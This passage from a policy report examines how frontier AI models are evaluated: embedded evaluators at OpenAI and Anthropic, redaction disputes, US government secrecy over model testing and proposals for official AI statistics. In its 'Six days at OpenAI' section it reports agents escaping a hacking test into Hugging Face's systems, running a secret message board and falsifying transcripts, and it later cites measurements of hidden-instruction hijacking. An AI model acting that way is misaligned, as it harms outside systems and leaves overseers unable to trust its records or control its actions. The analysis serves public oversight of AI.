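| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Some of its lessons and findings |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. The pilots are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment than the one it received. However, OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first assessment with a longer one in early 2027, which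 would examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

In every case, the developer selected the evaluator. OpenAI often also approves individual members of the team, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, while METR relies on donations and takes no fees, although it accepts free model access and computing credits from developers. METR reported in August that donors had committed about $71 million in six months, so losing a developer's goodwill would hurt it less than it would hurt a small firm that relies on fees.

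METR can't replace its access to a developer's models if the developer withdraws it. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to host any of these evaluators, so either company can end the arrangement or let it expire. The Apollo and Transluce pilots will end unless OpenAI agrees to extend them.

### Who decides what the report says

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". But in mid-October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over publication as recently as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and preventing anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

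Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that its past evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose that it has made major redactions.

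The two accounts overlap more than the replies suggest. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve some evaluators' reports, and Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. One of the sources said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by October 8. A week later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings and that METR could publicly object to any redaction it considered excessive, without revealing what the redaction covered. Newer evaluators such as SecureBio still need approval.

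In September, evaluators published an open letter with their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the developers and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it. METR's terms at Anthropic largely meet the first two conditions. Protection from retaliation is harder to secure by contract, because a developer can choose a different evaluator next time.

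A separate METR study of Anthropic suggests how much readers can miss when a report is redacted. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees and compare the public version of the company's August risk report with a private one. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier. It also concluded that the public report understated how much development was speeding up, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News.

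An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this. But Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that explaining the speedup could give others "a road map" for going faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator, who could check METR's estimate without publishing them.

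Under its terms, Apollo can publish information from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This reduces the risk of publishing gossip as fact. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But OpenAI also selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), so Apollo might never speak to that engineer. OpenAI did agree not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable.

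Employees may also be afraid to speak. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in an outside investigation of the company, apparently over how they shared information with outsiders. Thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could discourage others. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

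### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation those researchers had worked on is the best test so far of what private auditors can achieve after something goes wrong. It examined the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Goyal and colleagues describe the six-day visit by the three researchers from METR and Redwood Research as the only external investigation of the breach, and list its limits. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

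Each of the three would have had to read about 72 transcripts and 3,900 messages or files a day to cover all the material, so they left most of the reading to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

The investigation still produced important findings, including the agents' secret message board, the influence of a single coordinating agent and the falsified transcripts. Missing records can't undo these, because each demonstrably happened. The limits matter more for claims that something did not happen, such as that no agent attacked another target.

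The three researchers had old transcripts but not the model, so they could not test what had caused the behaviour. AISI could test this with GPT-6 Astra, and found that the model's attacks outside the exercise almost stopped once the instructions ruled out the internet.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said they also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that they had not wanted to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their drafting and editing. Although nobody was paying them for a favourable report, they still had to consider whether other developers would give them access in future.

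California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may dispute that description in court. But the state can investigate all 80 incidents and ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over its records, whereas METR and Redwood could examine only the incident OpenAI had invited them to investigate.

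### How a government could oversee the auditors

Private auditors can do some things better than a public body. They can pay enough to hire people whom developers would otherwise recruit, and they can start work within days if a developer is willing. A developer may speak more openly to an auditor that can't fine it. One audit could also serve several governments, which might have helped Britain when AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1. Private auditors can also keep publishing when a government would rather not, as METR did after CAISI stopped issuing reports.

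Governments can demand records from a developer that refuses to share them, use secret intelligence about weapons to test models, and punish false statements. A private auditor who finds a serious danger can only warn the company and, if the contract allows, the public. A public body can give private auditors some of these powers by licensing them, assigning them to developers and rechecking their work.

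Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress set up this non-profit body in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved misleading accounts from the energy company Enron. The board inspects the work of firms that audit public companies and can fine or bar them, and a government agency approves its standards. In 2023, its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. That figure overstates the problem because inspectors look for risky audits, but it suggests that a licence alone can't guarantee good work, even in an old profession.

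The threat of losing a licence works better on some auditors than on others. Suppose an unwelcome but honest report gives an auditor a 40% chance of losing the client. A public body rechecks enough reports to catch 18% of those that an auditor has softened, as in the earlier example of inspections, and an auditor it catches loses its licence and all its clients. If every client is worth the same, softening the report pays when

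chance of losing the client > chance of detection × number of clients

An auditor with one client gains by softening its findings, because 40% is more than 18%. With two clients it still gains slightly, since twice 18% is 36%. With three, the total is 54%, so the auditor does better by being honest. The ban developers discussed in October on evaluators working at two companies at once could therefore make auditors easier to influence, even as it protects trade secrets. Separate teams, like the one METR keeps at Anthropic, are a better way to protect those secrets.

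Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows why regulators shouldn't rely too heavily on an auditor's fear of losing its other clients. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain from approving misleading accounts. But the partners who handled Enron's accounts had much more at stake in keeping the client. A regulator should therefore look at how an auditor pays the people who sign its reports, as well as how many clients it has.

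An auditor that the developer can't dismiss has little reason to soften its report, even if that developer is its only client. Gujarat's pollution regulator came close to this when it assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. The EU can already appoint outside experts to evaluate a model without giving the developer a veto. A US body could choose teams from a list of licensed auditors and give each a fixed term of perhaps two years. Placing six people at each of the five main American developers would cost $15 million a year, assuming $500,000 per person including overheads. That is more than CAISI's budget, but less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in an average year of its partnership with Accenture. A levy on developers could cover it, and Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled funding to paying its evaluator directly.

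To recheck audits, the public body would need a right to see the auditor's working papers, including the developer's transcripts. It could re-mark a random sample from each audit, as in the earlier example with 100 transcripts, without having to store all the papers. If the results differed too much, it could send its own testers to the developer. Auditors would have to keep these files safe. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

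A government could start before passing a licensing law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public agencies require audits when they buy AI, especially for defence and health. The agencies could accept only audits whose auditors are free to publish their conclusions and show regulators the unredacted report.

Developers could still remove an auditor they disliked, but a disclosure rule would make it harder to do so quietly. When a company listed on an American stock exchange changes its financial auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor must then state publicly whether it agrees with the company's description. Under a similar rule for AI, the public would learn when a developer had ended an evaluator's access and whether the evaluator disputed the reason.

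## What can go wrong when the government holds the data?

A government testing body depends on politicians, just as private auditors depend on developers for access. Those politicians may have their own reasons to hide or influence what it finds. In 2026 the US government stopped telling the public what its tests had found.

### How American testing went quiet

On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By May 11 the announcement was gone from the department's website, and officials gave no immediate explanation (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried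 by Hindustan Times.

President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). It directs three bodies to create a classified test of how well models can hack (White House, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*): the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. Together they set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed it and therefore count as "covered frontier models".

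Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom developers and officials choose together. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence. It doesn't mention CAISI, although the three bodies must consult its parent institute.

About a week after the signing, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models internally. The order allowed 60 days to set up the classified test and the voluntary framework, so the pause could have ended in August. But CAISI had not resumed publication by November 8, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

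Officials finished the Trump administration's AI framework around August 1 and explained it to invited companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day that they did not plan to publish it. The White House argued that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret for national security. A spokesperson said that the other parts being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

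Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It first received 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, which Marcus describes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list that came with the refusal.

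| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | July 31 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential deliberations |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Confidential deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

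The first message came five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving customers for early access before they had finished the rules. When Protect Democracy asked for the framework's legal basis, the only record the government identified was a draft order that Trump had not signed.

CAISI's place in the government changed too. On October 12, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story published by CNA, relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

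The latest official step came on December 3, when officials and the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A board committee at each company would aim to review its compliance by January 31, 2027.

### The case for moving closer

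A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration decides AI policy. The argument is reasonable, since a tester's warning that a model can attack power grids may be useless unless it reaches someone who can act on it within a day. The Associated Press also reports the view that closeness to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence, and perhaps more money.

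The security agencies have knowledge that CAISI lacks. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise in the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. NSA staff know which targets foreign hackers are attacking and which methods work, so they can write tests that nobody outside the government could. They also have reason to keep those tests secret, because a published list of tasks would show enemies what the US considers dangerous.

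A column in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* also defends secret testing. It concedes that such testing won't reassure the public, but presents the framework mainly as a way to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence. A government would want to keep that private. On this view, the framework was never meant to show the public that a model was safe, which no tester could do anyway.

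Budd nevertheless asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He pointed out that its reports had warned American companies about security weaknesses in Chinese models. CAISI had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as recently as May 1, so the halt also deprived the administration of one of its better arguments for buying American. AISI shows that an evaluator can work closely with its government and still publish. It is part of a British ministry and briefs the government, but in August it published an account of its own embarrassing accident and named the models involved.

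### A duty to publish

Groups from across American politics objected to the secrecy. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and two groups that usually favour less regulation, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but not the standards or the structure of the process.

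Londoño (2026) made a similar argument for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. An official evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, which it can't do if it is kept secret. Londoño would withhold details that could help an attacker, but publish the criteria that evaluators use and the definition of a covered model, which is much less dangerous than a transcript of a successful attack.

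A law requiring publication would have barred Cairncross from stopping CAISI's reports with an instruction, but a recent case at the Pentagon shows how an administration can get around such a law. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new weapons work, must by law post its annual reports to Congress online. In 2026 the office removed its public reports, including ones that had been available for years, and readers now need a Defense Department access card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports the official explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a picture of American weaknesses from the reports.

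The duty still kept the reports public for years and gave two members of Congress a specific breach to complain about, whereas CAISI broke no such duty when it fell silent. A law for AI would work better if it set a deadline and let outsiders sue when an agency missed it. It could also let developers publish the government's findings about their own models. OpenAI printed AISI's unflattering results in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, and officials who wanted to suppress those results would have had to persuade both AISI and the company. This wouldn't help when the developer also wanted to suppress the results, so a duty on the government to publish would still matter.

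A publication law would also have to deal with classification. Executive Order 14409 makes the hacking test classified from the start, so a law that required publishing only unclassified results might reveal nothing about hacking. Congress could require a short public notice for each model, so that customers would at least know a test had taken place. The notice would give the version, the dates of testing, the kinds of danger covered and whether officials had raised a serious concern.

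### Directors who can say no

In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days into the job. The Journal reported that some officials thought the reason was the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The next director resigned after a few months, and since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has also run CAISI. Staff who saw this may hesitate to write a report that embarrasses the White House or a company it favours.

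Officials stopped CAISI from publishing its findings. There is no public evidence that they changed any of them, but changes are much harder to detect in unpublished reports. While CAISI published its reports, outsiders could compare its scores for Chinese models with their own.

Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was turning model safety into a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The leadership of the task force Trump created in October supports this reading. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the director of national intelligence heads it, and that its other leaders include the Pentagon's technology chief and Andrew Ferguson. Ferguson chairs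 the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. All of the leaders report to the president and his chief of staff. A developer could reasonably fear that a dispute with one part of the government would affect how another part treats it.

A fixed term for the director is meant to reduce such pressure. It would have made the April dismissal more awkward, but probably not impossible. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who had a four-year term, hours after a weak jobs report. Congress could also let the president remove CAISI's director only for misconduct or neglect. But in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. CAISI has much less power than that bureau, so its director might be easier to protect.

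Even a director with complete job security could not have prevented the events of May and June, because the White House gave its instructions to the whole centre and the Commerce Department controls the website. A fixed term would help more if the law also gave the director the final say over publication, since an official trying to stop a report would then have to break or change the law.

### The agency that sets the bar and measures the jump

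The choice of counting rule matters more when the same agency also sets the threshold. Suppose the secret threshold is a 60% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and the NSA tests the invented developer's model. The 400 attempts described at the beginning give 58% if the NSA counts every attempt, which puts the model below the threshold. They give 64% if it leaves out the refusals and 85% if it counts tasks that the model solved at least once, and both scores put the model above the threshold. An agency that picks the counting rule after seeing the scores can justify either result, and an outsider who doesn't know the rule can't challenge it.

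The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for this reason, arguing that nobody with the relevant expertise stands outside the process to catch the NSA's mistakes. The order requires the NSA to share the work of setting the threshold, and the NSA's director must consult other officials before designating a model, but all of those involved belong to the same administration.

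Many regulators both write standards and apply them. The FDA, for example, decides what evidence a drug needs and then judges whether a company has provided it. The difference with AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, is that regulators of drugs, cars and the environment publish criteria, take public comments or leave records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine.

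The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres work mainly for the government, usually under long contracts, but are run by universities, non-profits or companies. Its examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The final decision would stay with the agencies. The federation acknowledges that this extra step would take time and money.

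Such a centre could have re-marked the 400 attempts and told the NSA that its answer depended on the counting rule. It could also have helped with the loss of skilled staff. CISA, one of the three bodies behind the classified test, shrank by 28%, from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. CISA later planned to hire more than 300 people, but new staff need time to learn the job. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, these centres' long relationship with a sponsoring agency is supposed to help them recruit and keep experts. Their staff would also be harder to dismiss in a political quarrel, because the government doesn't employ them directly.

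But the proposal would have done little about secrecy or political pressure. Although the centres are independent of the developers, they depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that publicly contradicted the NSA would be criticising part of the department that pays it. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its money after an order from the defence secretary, which shows how deeply the department can cut an evaluator's resources.

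Congress could reduce this problem by choosing a civilian sponsor. Twelve agencies sponsored 42 such centres when the Congressional Research Service described the system, and CAISI's parent institute already sponsors one for cybersecurity. The contract could also require each centre to send its unedited assessment to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified reports. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, goes further and proposes a network of institutes at universities and non-profits that would publish their methods and results. These institutes would be harder for one official to silence, but they would test without much of the secret intelligence that makes the NSA useful.

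### Permission without a licence

Since the framework is voluntary, a developer can legally release a model without waiting. Refusing to wait may still be unwise, given the June export order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators wrote that the government first gave no public reason for the order and later described the problem as a narrow jailbreak. Officials and Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and on the same day OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

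*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) notes that the order, although voluntary in form, creates a government-managed review period. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", Semafor reported.

A delay can cost far more than a fine. If a new model would bring in $2 billion a year, waiting 30 days costs

$2 billion × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $164 million

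in lost or postponed revenue. That is about 160 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's SB-53, so an official who can delay a release has much more power over the developer than the state does. The official doesn't have to threaten anything, because every developer remembers what happened to Anthropic in June.

The uncertainty may also drive customers towards Chinese models. A hospital that lost access to a model overnight would have good reason to choose a supplier whose models American officials can't cut off. The senators noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though the rise may have had other causes.

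The senators asked the administration nine questions, including what standards it uses, whether outside experts can take part, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. With a published standard, Anthropic could have argued in June that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a worldwide shutdown, and a deadline for appeals might have shortened the 18 days.

Letters from senators don't compel an answer. Senators from the minority party can't normally issue a subpoena by themselves, and Budd, who belonged to the majority, only made a request. Congress could do more by making CAISI's funding conditional on publication. It could also require officials to write down any request to delay or change a model and send a copy to a committee within days. That requirement would have covered OpenAI's talks about GPT-5.6, which produced no public order that anyone could appeal.

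Courts are even less well placed. American law exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies, so a judge would have had limited power over the June order unless Anthropic could show that it was unconstitutional. The freedom of information case has also been slow. Protect Democracy told the court in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records was "measured in weeks". The refusal came 12 weeks after the group's request, and in that time OpenAI and Anthropic had released at least five new models.

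The lawsuit did produce the list of withheld records, which is the only reason the public knows that officials had written to AI companies about trusted partners before the framework existed. A judge can also read the seven pages in private and decide whether the government has withheld too much. But judges often defer to officials on national security. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed. Courts can uncover some of what happened, but probably too late to affect a particular release.

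### Trusted partners and favoured customers

Companies outside the August 4 briefing knew neither the threshold nor how to become a trusted partner, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the same was true of the general public and much of the industry. A bank that gets a new model early can use it to find and fix its weaknesses before criminals have a similar tool, while a smaller bank that isn't a trusted partner has to wait. The coalition warns in its letter that a framework known only to the largest AI companies could also entrench them against smaller and open-source developers.

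The review reportedly applies only to the strongest American models, so small developers may avoid the delay but miss the chance to have government experts find flaws in their models. Nobody has shown that officials chose a partner for political reasons. But Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has earned suspicion by playing companies off against one another and by retaliating against AI companies that limited how their technology could be used.

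The government said the 28 messages contained information from confidential customer lists, which is a fair reason to withhold the names but not the criteria. The Federation of American Scientists wants CAISI's parent institute to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital or water company could then see whether it qualified, and ask why if officials turned it down. Published criteria alone wouldn't have prevented favouritism, because officials could still bend them. Someone outside the White House, such as an inspector general or a congressional auditor, would need to check the list against the criteria periodically, and could do so without revealing any names.

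The government is also a customer for frontier models. *White House Issues New Executive Order as AI Advances Continue*, an article by lawyers in Chambers, interprets the order as an attempt to give government buyers priority access to powerful new models. An agency that wants to use a model for hacking may be reluctant to reveal how dangerous the model is, or to ask the developer to fix a flaw the agency could exploit against an enemy.

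A government archive of transcripts showing how frontier models break into computers would be valuable to thieves, as an NSA hacking tool was. For years the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could use it for spying. Hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. About a month later, attackers used the tool in WannaCry, which hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it.

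One remedy is to separate the tester from the buyer and give the tester a deadline for telling developers about flaws. CAISI, which doesn't conduct espionage, reported the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI, which fixed them. Giving more of the testing to the NSA moves the US away from that arrangement. A research centre sponsored by the Defense Department wouldn't solve the problem either, because the department would be one of the buyers.

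### What a pass would mean

An official test can make people less careful. Suppose that ten of every 100 models have a serious flaw and that customers' own checks catch half of these, so five flawed models go into use. The government then introduces a test that catches four of the ten. If customers keep checking and the two methods miss flaws independently, only three flawed models get through:

10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3

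But if customers see the official pass and stop checking, six flaws get through, which is worse than having no official test. An official test does harm in this way whenever it catches fewer flaws than the checks it replaces. If the test is secret, customers can't tell whether that is the case.

The order's test also covers only hacking. A model that falls below the threshold could still help someone make a biological weapon or deceive its users, but people who read a headline saying the government had reviewed it might assume otherwise. The developer can't correct this impression by publishing the criteria, because it received the framework in confidence. A short public notice for each model would help here too, if it listed the dangers officials had not tested for.

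Londoño also asks whether people harmed by a model can sue if its developer made a false safety claim and the government still approved it. American courts have answered this differently for different products. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks most state-law lawsuits claiming the device was unsafe. A year later it allowed a patient to sue over the warning label on an FDA-approved drug. Congress could settle the matter for AI by stating that a government test does not protect a developer from lawsuits. Developers would then still have a reason to look for flaws that the government had missed.

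## What would official statistics on frontier AI look like?

Governments already publish figures on inflation, jobs and trade that depend on confidential company data. Firms tell a statistical office their prices, payrolls and sales, and the office publishes totals on a date it announced well in advance. People would notice at once if the monthly inflation figure failed to appear, but most had no reason to notice when the White House told CAISI to stop publishing.

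### What makes a figure official

The UN General Assembly set out the basic rules in its Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics. Citizens are entitled to public information, so statistical offices should publish useful figures impartially and choose their methods on strictly professional grounds. According to *Fundamental Principles*, the version published by Greece's statistical office, ELSTAT, they should also explain their sources and methods, and may publicly correct people who misuse their figures. Guidance in CARICOM's *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* adds that releases should not recommend policies. An office could therefore report that models had become twice as good at hacking, but not recommend that developers pause.

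The UN can't enforce its principles for official statistics, so their effect depends largely on national law. In Britain, a 2007 act created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament instead of a minister. British statisticians normally announce the date of a release at least four weeks ahead, and in 2017 the Office for National Statistics stopped letting ministers see its figures early. That year the authority's chair publicly rebuked the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, for misusing a figure on Britain's payments to the EU. A similar body for AI could correct a minister who called a model safe because it had passed one hacking test.

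Legal independence doesn't always protect statisticians. As head of ELSTAT, Greece's statistical office, Andreas Georgiou raised the estimate of the country's 2009 budget deficit to more than 15% of GDP. The EU's statistical office accepted the figure, but Greek prosecutors pursued Georgiou for years. In 2017 a court gave him a suspended sentence for not putting the figure to a vote of his board.

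### What a developer might tell a statistician

Principle 6, as published by the UK Statistics Authority (2015), makes data on individual people and companies strictly confidential and allows statistical offices to use it only for statistics. CIPSEA, the main American law on this, forbids using such data for regulation or law enforcement, and an employee who knowingly discloses a firm's data can go to prison for up to five years.

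Suppose a developer's agents entered outsiders' computers without permission 12 times last year, and the victims noticed only two of the break-ins. If the developer tells the FTC about the other ten, it may supply evidence against itself. If it reports all 12 to a statistical office under CIPSEA, the office can add them to other firms' numbers but can't pass the developer's report to the FTC.

In 1961 the Supreme Court let the FTC demand a paper company's own copies of confidential forms the company had sent to the Census Bureau. Congress extended protection to such copies the following year, but it can also withdraw protection. It suspended census confidentiality during the Second World War, and the bureau then gave the Secret Service information about individual Japanese Americans. A developer might reasonably wonder how long a promise of confidentiality would last if officials came to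 see AI as a wartime matter.

Such a promise of confidentiality would keep a great deal from regulators. If reported break-ins rose from 20 to 60 in a quarter, the AI Office would see the increase but would have to use its own powers to find out which developer was responsible. A statistician who learned that one model was especially dangerous couldn't warn anyone. A statistical survey therefore can't replace the duty to report serious incidents.

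Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports to penalize pilots, but NASA passes on those that describe accidents or crimes. A reporting scheme for AI developers could make a similar exception for imminent danger to life, as long as the law defined it narrowly enough for developers to keep reporting everything else.

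### What governments measure already

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments lacked sufficiently detailed and timely information to govern AI well. They warned that companies would exploit this gap to release technology that harmed others. They proposed that governments set up systems to measure AI research, its use and its effects, and pay outside groups to do some of the work. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from within the industry.

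Governments have since made the most progress on measuring use. In September 2023, the US Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in a frequent survey. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that the share of companies with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. These surveys were easy to add because the offices already had lists of businesses, staff to question them and legal powers to collect the answers. Because thousands of companies respond, the totals also reveal almost nothing about any one of them.

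There are far fewer official figures on capability and safety. AISI's trends report comes closest to official statistics, but AISI is part of a ministry and has no legal duty to publish on a fixed date. Whittlestone and Clark suggested counting research papers to see which countries lead, but this would now miss much frontier research because developers keep a lot of their most valuable work secret.

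Private groups have filled the gap. METR regularly estimates the length of programming tasks that models can complete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person organisation whose chart Wall Street investors study closely. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two before.

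The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 evaluations, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. The tracker covers dangers that no official series covers. One evaluation measures how often hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model. The rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for a Nemotron model from Nvidia. Gray Swan pays for the published evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it is developing 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose model had the worst result.

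These groups work faster than most statistical offices, and their methods are often good. But they can change or drop a series whenever they like, and critics dispute what the results mean. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that many of METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the people whose times set the scale were a small and biased sample. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. METR has published similar evidence in its *Notes*, which report that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified.

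A government could hire these groups and still control the method and the schedule. Similarly, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics pays the Census Bureau to conduct the interviews used to calculate the unemployment rate.

### Five series a government could start

| Series | Unit | Source | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in hacking, biology, software and AI research | Human hours of work the best model can complete 80% of the time | A public testing body | Quarterly |
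| Safeguard failures | Expert hours needed to break a safeguard, and failures per 1,000 real requests of a given kind | The testing body and samples of developers' logs | Twice a year |
| Incidents | Unauthorised entries into outside computers per million hours of agent work | Confidential reports from developers | Quarterly |
| Computing power | Operations used to train each model, and shares spent on research, safety and customers | Confidential survey of developers and data centres | Twice a year |
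| Internal use | Share of AI research tasks that AI leads | Confidential survey, with outside checks | Twice a year |

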